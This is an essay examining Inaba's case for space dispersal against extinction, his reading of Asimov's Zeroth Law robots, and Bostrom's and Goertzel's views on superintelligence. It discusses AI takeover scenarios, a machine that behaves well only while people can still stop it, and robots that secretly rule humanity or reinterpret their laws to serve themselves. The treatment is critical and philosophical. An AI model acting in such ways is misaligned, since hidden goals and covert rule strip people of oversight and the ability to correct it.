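Inaba's alternative to a singleton is to divide humanity among self-sufficient settlements. He thinks people might build these colonies inside asteroids or under the surface of the Moon and Mars over a thousand years or so. A catastrophe that ruined the whole Earth would then affect only part of humanity. The colonies could not take in Earth's population during a disaster, because moving billions of people might take a century. But even a colony of a million people could preserve a copy of human knowledge and the genetic information of other living things. Inaba considers this important because a global disaster might destroy basic science and technology as well as lives and property.

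The settlements would have to stay physically separate and exchange little except information, or a disaster could spread from one to the next. In the "contact paradox" article, Inaba adds that dispersal would make trial and error possible again, because if one group failed, the others could learn from it.

He thinks the speed of light would also keep a central government from controlling the settlements. A radio signal takes just over a second to reach the Moon but between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a reply takes just as long. People on different planets could not hold a conversation or operate each other's machines in real time. Inaba thinks a singleton would probably lose control of the settlements even if it had founded them.

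Communication delay is a strong argument against a dense shared network like the one on Earth, but a weaker one against central rule within the solar system. European empires governed colonies for centuries by letters that took months to arrive. Delay matters much more between stars, where a reply takes years. Some forms of Bostrom's singleton, such as a common moral code, could work at any distance without constant messages. A machine singleton might also send out copies of itself with the same goals.

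### Who would go

Inaba admits that nobody at present has a sufficient motive to begin settling space. A catastrophe may be likely in the long run but is unlikely within any one lifetime, and the settlers would be saving an abstract human heritage, not themselves or their close descendants. Humanity as a whole might benefit, but it cannot decide and act as an agent, and none of the individuals, organisations and states that can would gain enough from the project. Protecting the Earth's environment is also cheaper and more certain than leaving it. Inaba cites the philosopher Makoto Kureha as one of those who doubt that the risk of extinction easily justifies settlement.

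Inaba expects space settlements, if they come at all, to grow from scattered ventures by groups pursuing their own interests. But in the "contact paradox" article he repeats his earlier view that mines and research stations in space would remain outposts, like oil rigs or polar bases, unless something else turned them into lasting communities. Modified humans or robots might find it easier to live in space, but he sees little demand for large numbers of either unless people are already settling there. He mentions flight from an oppressive order on Earth as another possible motive. He concedes that modern inventors often create a product first and the demand for it afterwards, so settlement might become a business despite his doubts.

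In an endnote, Inaba describes this as a recommendation to break ranks. People need a common order, but each person is tempted to leave its burdens to others. Bostrom's democratic singleton would overcome that temptation through legitimate collective decisions. Inaba thinks it more reliable to let some egoists escape, provided someone preserves the seeds of civilisation.

Inaba compares this view to that of an ecologist, a breeder or a herdsman who wants the species to flourish and does not insist on persuading its members as equals. He recognises that it differs from the view of a citizen deciding with others. The herdsman need not have great power, but he still decides for others what a good future would be. This is an uncomfortable position for Inaba, a liberal who had worried that preventing extinction could excuse almost anything. He acknowledges the difficulty but does not resolve it.

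### A threat that can travel

Dispersal works best against dangers that stay in one place. An asteroid that hits the Earth does not also hit Mars, and a disease cannot cross space unless someone carries it. A hostile superintelligence could cross space on its own. In one of Bostrom's examples, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system, including any colonies on Mars and in the asteroids, into a calculating device.

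If each of three settlements independently has a 10 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a machine that can destroy every settlement, the total rises to about 1.1 per cent, and no number of extra settlements can bring it below 1 per cent.

Settling other stars would gain time. But if the voyage took settlers 200 years, a machine that left a century later at twice the speed would arrive when they did. Bostrom makes a similar point about hostile aliens, who would need a long time to conquer a civilisation spread over a large region of space, though he still counts the result as an existential disaster.

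Exchanging knowledge also makes the settlements vulnerable, because harmful software can travel as a signal and arrive before any ship. Inaba cites research that includes computer viruses among the dangers of contact even with friendly aliens. If the settlements cut the link, they would be safer from such an attack but could no longer learn from one another's failures.

Scattered settlements might also come to fear each other. Inaba reports a dispute about whether deterrence would work between distant civilisations. J. M. Korhonen argues that the threat of retaliation could keep the peace between stars, while Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis think beings with no shared environment could not understand each other well enough for threats to work, so striking first would be the best strategy. Human settlements would begin with common languages and a common history, but they might lose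 this advantage over thousands of years, especially if their members changed themselves in different ways. Inaba hopes that living with such differences would prepare them to meet real aliens.

Inaba also considers the physicist David Deutsch's reply to Bostrom, that any AI is only another universal computer and so cannot be wholly beyond human understanding. Inaba agrees but thinks the gap in ability could still be as large as the one between people and insects. He takes some comfort in knowing that people do not fully understand or control insects. But insects survive partly because they are numerous and breed quickly, advantages that a few small space colonies would lack.

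Against this danger, preventing the machine from being built or released matters more than distance, and prevention requires the cooperation that Inaba considers so hard to secure. Companies or states could agree to the slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants without creating a singleton, but they would face Bostrom's old question about dangerous technologies: what would they gain by holding back if a less scrupulous country went ahead? Unlike a group that leaves to settle Mars, which need not endanger the people who stay behind, a developer that breaks an agreement on AI could endanger everyone, including the settlers.

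## Rule by well-meaning machines in Inaba's reading of Asimov

A machine might also take control of humanity to protect it. Inaba discusses this possibility through the work of Isaac Asimov, the American writer whose robot stories and *Foundation* novels eventually formed one long future history. In a 2023 article on Asimov, Inaba takes up the question he had used as the title of a 2019 book, "Do We Need a Galactic Empire?"

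### From three laws to a fourth

The young Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers, and called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. Inaba thinks such stories can also be read as racist. Asimov's own robots obey three laws:

1. A robot must not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
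3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

In Asimov's early stories, a robot is a finished product. If it behaves strangely, a human has usually made a mistake in designing it. In the 1970s, Asimov began to write about robots that learn and can therefore ask what their laws mean.

The blog post *Isaac Asimov thought originally and dialectically about robots* (2012) summarises a story in which robots question who counts as a human being. They learn to ignore superficial differences between people and to obey only the worthiest. They come to regard the difference between flesh and metal as superficial too, and conclude that they themselves are the humans most worthy of obedience.

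A robot can also ask what to do when protecting one person would endanger everyone else. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots Daneel and Giskard work out an answer in conversation. Their Zeroth Law forbids a robot to harm humanity, or to let humanity come to harm by doing nothing, and it outranks the other three laws. No human gave them this rule. Giskard admits he does not know exactly what "humanity" covers. A robot can see that a person is bleeding, but humanity is an abstract idea, so a robot has to judge each case for itself.

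A robot that only had to avoid harming humanity could stay out of politics, but one that must also prevent all harm to humanity has a reason to govern. Inaba describes the result as a clever and benevolent totalitarian regime in which the robots sometimes act as merciful dictators.

The same law later gives them a reason to stop, because people who depend on robots grow weak and the robots come to see this as a harm they are causing. *Isaac Asimov thought originally and dialectically about robots* describes another story in which giant machines that run the economy phase themselves out because they judge self-determination to be the greatest human good. Daneel and his fellow robots also withdraw, which is how Asimov finally explained, in the 1980s, why his Galactic Empire has no robots. But Daneel cannot accept the risk that humanity will die out, so he watches in secret for 20,000 years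 and intervenes when he thinks it necessary.

People who do not know they have a ruler cannot object to or replace him. Inaba calls the combined saga a self-deceptive kind of posthuman fiction, because the robots have in some sense become human and hide this from everyone else. He writes that machines superior to people could come to dominate them, and that this problem has recently been discussed under the terms "technological singularity" and "superintelligence". His footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an essay on the ethics of AI by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. He does not say how closely the problem Bostrom describes resembles the one Daneel poses.

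### Settlers, Spacers and Solaria

Inaba finds three possible futures in the robot novels. In one, the long-lived Spacers settle the galaxy with the help of robots, and in another, the short-lived Settlers do so without them. The third is that of the planet Solaria, whose people, the most extreme of the Spacers, have withdrawn into a closed paradise under perfect control. The Settlers win and found the Galactic Empire, although robots secretly guide them.

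Asimov rejects the Spacers' future because dependence on robots would make humans decline. Inaba considers this a weak reason. If the robots had become creative beings, he writes, their domination of declining biological humans would not be a serious problem. The Spacers also discriminate against the Settlers, but he doubts that a future led by robots would have to include such discrimination.

Inaba makes the remark about decline in parentheses and does not develop it. It fits his view that humanity is a chain of knowledge and care that machines could join. But he does not distinguish here between a population that shrinks because people choose to have fewer children and the very different case of one that robots push aside. Creativity is also a low standard for a successor, since even the grass-counting machine might invent brilliant ways of counting.

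The people of Solaria count only themselves as the "human beings" whom the Three Laws protect, which leaves outsiders open to violence. Inaba objects to this, but points out that his objection does not explain why a small, stable and happy community would be wrong in itself.

One possible defence of the Empire comes from psychohistory, Asimov's imaginary mathematics for predicting the behaviour of very large populations. If people acted independently, the typical error in predicting their average behaviour would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. Taking an individual's variation as 100 per cent, the error is 1 per cent for Solaria's 10,000 people and about 0.003 per cent for a billion. The Empire has around a quadrillion people, so the error is about three millionths of 1 per cent. Inaba doubts that anyone would need so many people to make predictions, and suggests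 that Solaria could manage its few inhabitants individually.

### Average and total happiness

Inaba treats the choice between Solaria and the Empire as a dispute within utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much happiness as possible. Average utilitarians want the greatest happiness per person and do not count population size as a good in itself. Total utilitarians add up everyone's happiness, so for them another happy person makes the world better if nobody else becomes less happy.

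| Society | People | Happiness of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaria | 10 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| Empire | 100 | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Empire that gains from diversity | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

In the second row, an average utilitarian prefers Solaria and a total utilitarian prefers the Empire. An objection to the total view is that it also ranks 1,000 people with a happiness of 1 above those 100 people with a happiness of 5. Parfit called an extreme case of this the Repugnant Conclusion.

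Inaba argues for the Empire on the grounds that settling space would make people more diverse. Settlers would adapt to many different environments, first culturally and eventually physically. A larger and more varied population would also produce more art, discoveries and inventions, which in the long run would make each person happier (the third row of the table).

He suggests that this could be read as an argument for total over average utilitarianism. But both views favour the Empire in the third row, so the example gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The result also depends on the size of the gain. If diversity raised each person's happiness only from 5 to 8, an average utilitarian would still choose Solaria.

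### The argument for Galaxia

*Foundation and Earth* (1986) adds a fourth future. Daneel, exhausted from watching over humanity for so long, wants to merge all human minds into a single intelligence called Galaxia. He has already tried this on one planet, Gaia. The merger would solve his problem with the Zeroth Law, because humanity would become one concrete being whose interests he could identify. He leaves the decision to Trevize, who has always defended the individual. Trevize nevertheless chooses Galaxia, because he expects humanity to meet rivals from other galaxies and thinks it must unite to survive.

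Inaba finds this reason unpersuasive and builds a better one from Parfit's work on personal identity. The application to Galaxia is Inaba's, and it runs as follows:

1. A person is not an indivisible unit. Each person consists of many connected fragments of consciousness.
2. Utilitarians should therefore care about the fragments, and not only about whole persons.
3. A group of people also consists of such fragments, so a group could in principle be one mind.
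4. If a merger preserves every fragment, it does not kill anyone.
5. The merged mind contains all the pleasure that the separate people had, so the merger is compatible with the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

Suppose three people with happiness of 3, 4 and 5 merge into one. Their total happiness is 12 before and after, so a total utilitarian has no complaint. The average rises from 4 to 12 because only one person is left. An average utilitarian who counted persons would have to call this an enormous improvement, even though nothing feels better to anyone.

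The fourth step is the most doubtful. Some experiences, such as surprise at what a friend says or relief at being alone, depend on being separate from other people. A mind that contained both friends might remember such experiences but could hardly go on having them.

Followers of Kant can reject Galaxia at once, because they regard the person as the basic unit of morality and deny that one person's pleasure can be added to another's. Inaba wants an argument against Galaxia that a utilitarian could also accept.

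### Diversity and distance

Inaba first considers the threat from other civilisations that persuaded Trevize. He argues that contact with them is very unlikely and would probably go no further than an exchange of information. Human settlers might in any case become as strange to one another as aliens. Soon after his decision, Trevize begins to suspect that the Solarians, who have changed themselves into hermaphrodites, are already outsiders to humankind. Inaba adds that the Zeroth Law could be taken to protect all intelligent life, in which case uniting humanity against everyone else would repeat the chauvinism that Asimov condemned in the Spacers.

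His main reply is that a merger would destroy diversity. Even a utilitarian who sees no value in diversity for its own sake should want the discoveries and inventions that come from it.

This reply conflicts with the fourth step of the argument for Galaxia. If the merged mind kept everything its members thought, it would keep their different ideas too. Inaba could answer that the members would still lose their independence. Separate societies can try incompatible ways of life at the same time and compare the results, while a single mind has to decide which to try. This answer is plausible, but it makes the case against Galaxia depend on whether many independent minds would discover more than a single vast mind would, which nobody knows.

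Inaba's physical objection is firmer. Nothing travels faster than light, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a galaxy-wide mind like Galaxia would be impossible in practice. Only a planet-wide mind like Gaia could exist, and Inaba thinks a Gaia with no prospect of becoming Galaxia would differ little from Solaria. That leaves a choice between a planet-wide mind and a loose network of distant settlements. He favours the network, partly because it would give people somewhere to go if a society on Earth began to suppress individuality, even with good intentions.

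But these two futures can be combined. A loose network could consist of many Gaias that differ in character but have no free individuals. Distance would stop one planet from ruling another, but would not protect people from a well-meaning machine that travelled with them.

### Good intentions and wrong goals

Daneel's rule is troubling even though he cares about people, whereas Bostrom mainly fears a machine that does not. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) explains in *Superintelligence*, a review article named after Bostrom's book, that Bostrom and Yudkowsky think of an intelligent system as something that maximises rewards. They worry about a very powerful system that is rewarded for something foolish, such as filling the universe with paperclips.

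Asimov's robots give up power because they think about what is good for people and realise that their own rule is harmful. Their reasoning leads them to this only because they already want people to flourish. A paperclip machine could reason just as well, but it would find better ways to make paperclips and have no reason to step aside. Its makers might not notice the danger until too late, since Bostrom argues that such a machine could behave well for as long as people were still able to stop it. Good behaviour would then be poor evidence of good goals. *Isaac Asimov thought originally and dialectically about robots* mentions a similar case from Asimov, in which nobody can tell whether an honest politician is a good man or a robot, because both would behave in the same way.

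According to Goertzel, Bostrom expects superhuman machines to follow human-level ones within years, not decades, and thinks human extinction is very likely unless their makers meet strict conditions. On that view, even a 1 per cent chance that human-level machines will arrive soon deserves serious attention. If their arrival were certain to kill all eight billion people, a 1 per cent chance of it would mean 80 million expected deaths.

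Goertzel agrees that the step to superhuman machines would probably be short. He objects that Bostrom's arguments show only that a terrible outcome is possible, while informal discussion often treats it as likely. He also thinks the danger comes from reward maximisation, which is only one way to build an AI. He contrasts it with the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a mind organises itself and develops together with a changing environment. Inaba's person-like robot, which acquires judgement by living in society, seems closer to this model, though Inaba does not make the comparison.

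A mind that keeps developing may be less likely to pursue one foolish goal forever, but its makers know less about what it will come to want. Daneel happened to remain kind, but he helped write a law that overrides the three his makers gave him.

Inaba comes closest to Bostrom's problem in discussing the robots' trouble with the word "humanity". Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky grew increasingly impressed by how hard it is to state clearly what "friendly to humans" means, and to make a machine keep to that meaning as it becomes far more intelligent than its makers. Both difficulties occur in Asimov. The Solarians define "human beings" too narrowly, and the robots that consider themselves the worthiest humans change the meaning of the orders they received.

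Inaba treats these mainly as ethical questions about who deserves protection, and he is sympathetic to a definition that includes some robots and aliens. From Bostrom's perspective, the robots' change of definition would itself be a warning, because they were instructed to serve people and reasoned their way to serving themselves.

Inaba's 2023 article does not discuss how to give a machine the right goals. In the Kochi lecture he says that a robot with human-level autonomy but little resemblance to people would be hard to build or would cause serious problems, and in the Kyoto article he doubts that built-in restrictions can be absolute. Neither point addresses which goal a robot's makers should choose, and it is unclear whether the 2019 book goes further.

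Inaba's analysis of Asimov is useful for that choice, although he does not present it this way. Given the figures in the first two rows of the table, a machine that maximised average happiness would build Solaria, while one that maximised the total would build the Empire. If it accepted the argument from Parfit, it might merge everyone. A machine could also raise the average by getting rid of unhappy people. If three people have happiness of 3, 6 and 9, removing the first raises the average from 6 to 7.5. All of these goals sound kind, and a machine could carry out any of them exactly as its makers had written it.

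In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers Yudkowsky's proposal for getting around this difficulty. The makers would instruct the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and to act on the wishes that they would then share. They would not give it a final list of values. Daneel also hands the question back to humanity, but he asks only one man, Trevize, who decides for everyone in the galaxy.
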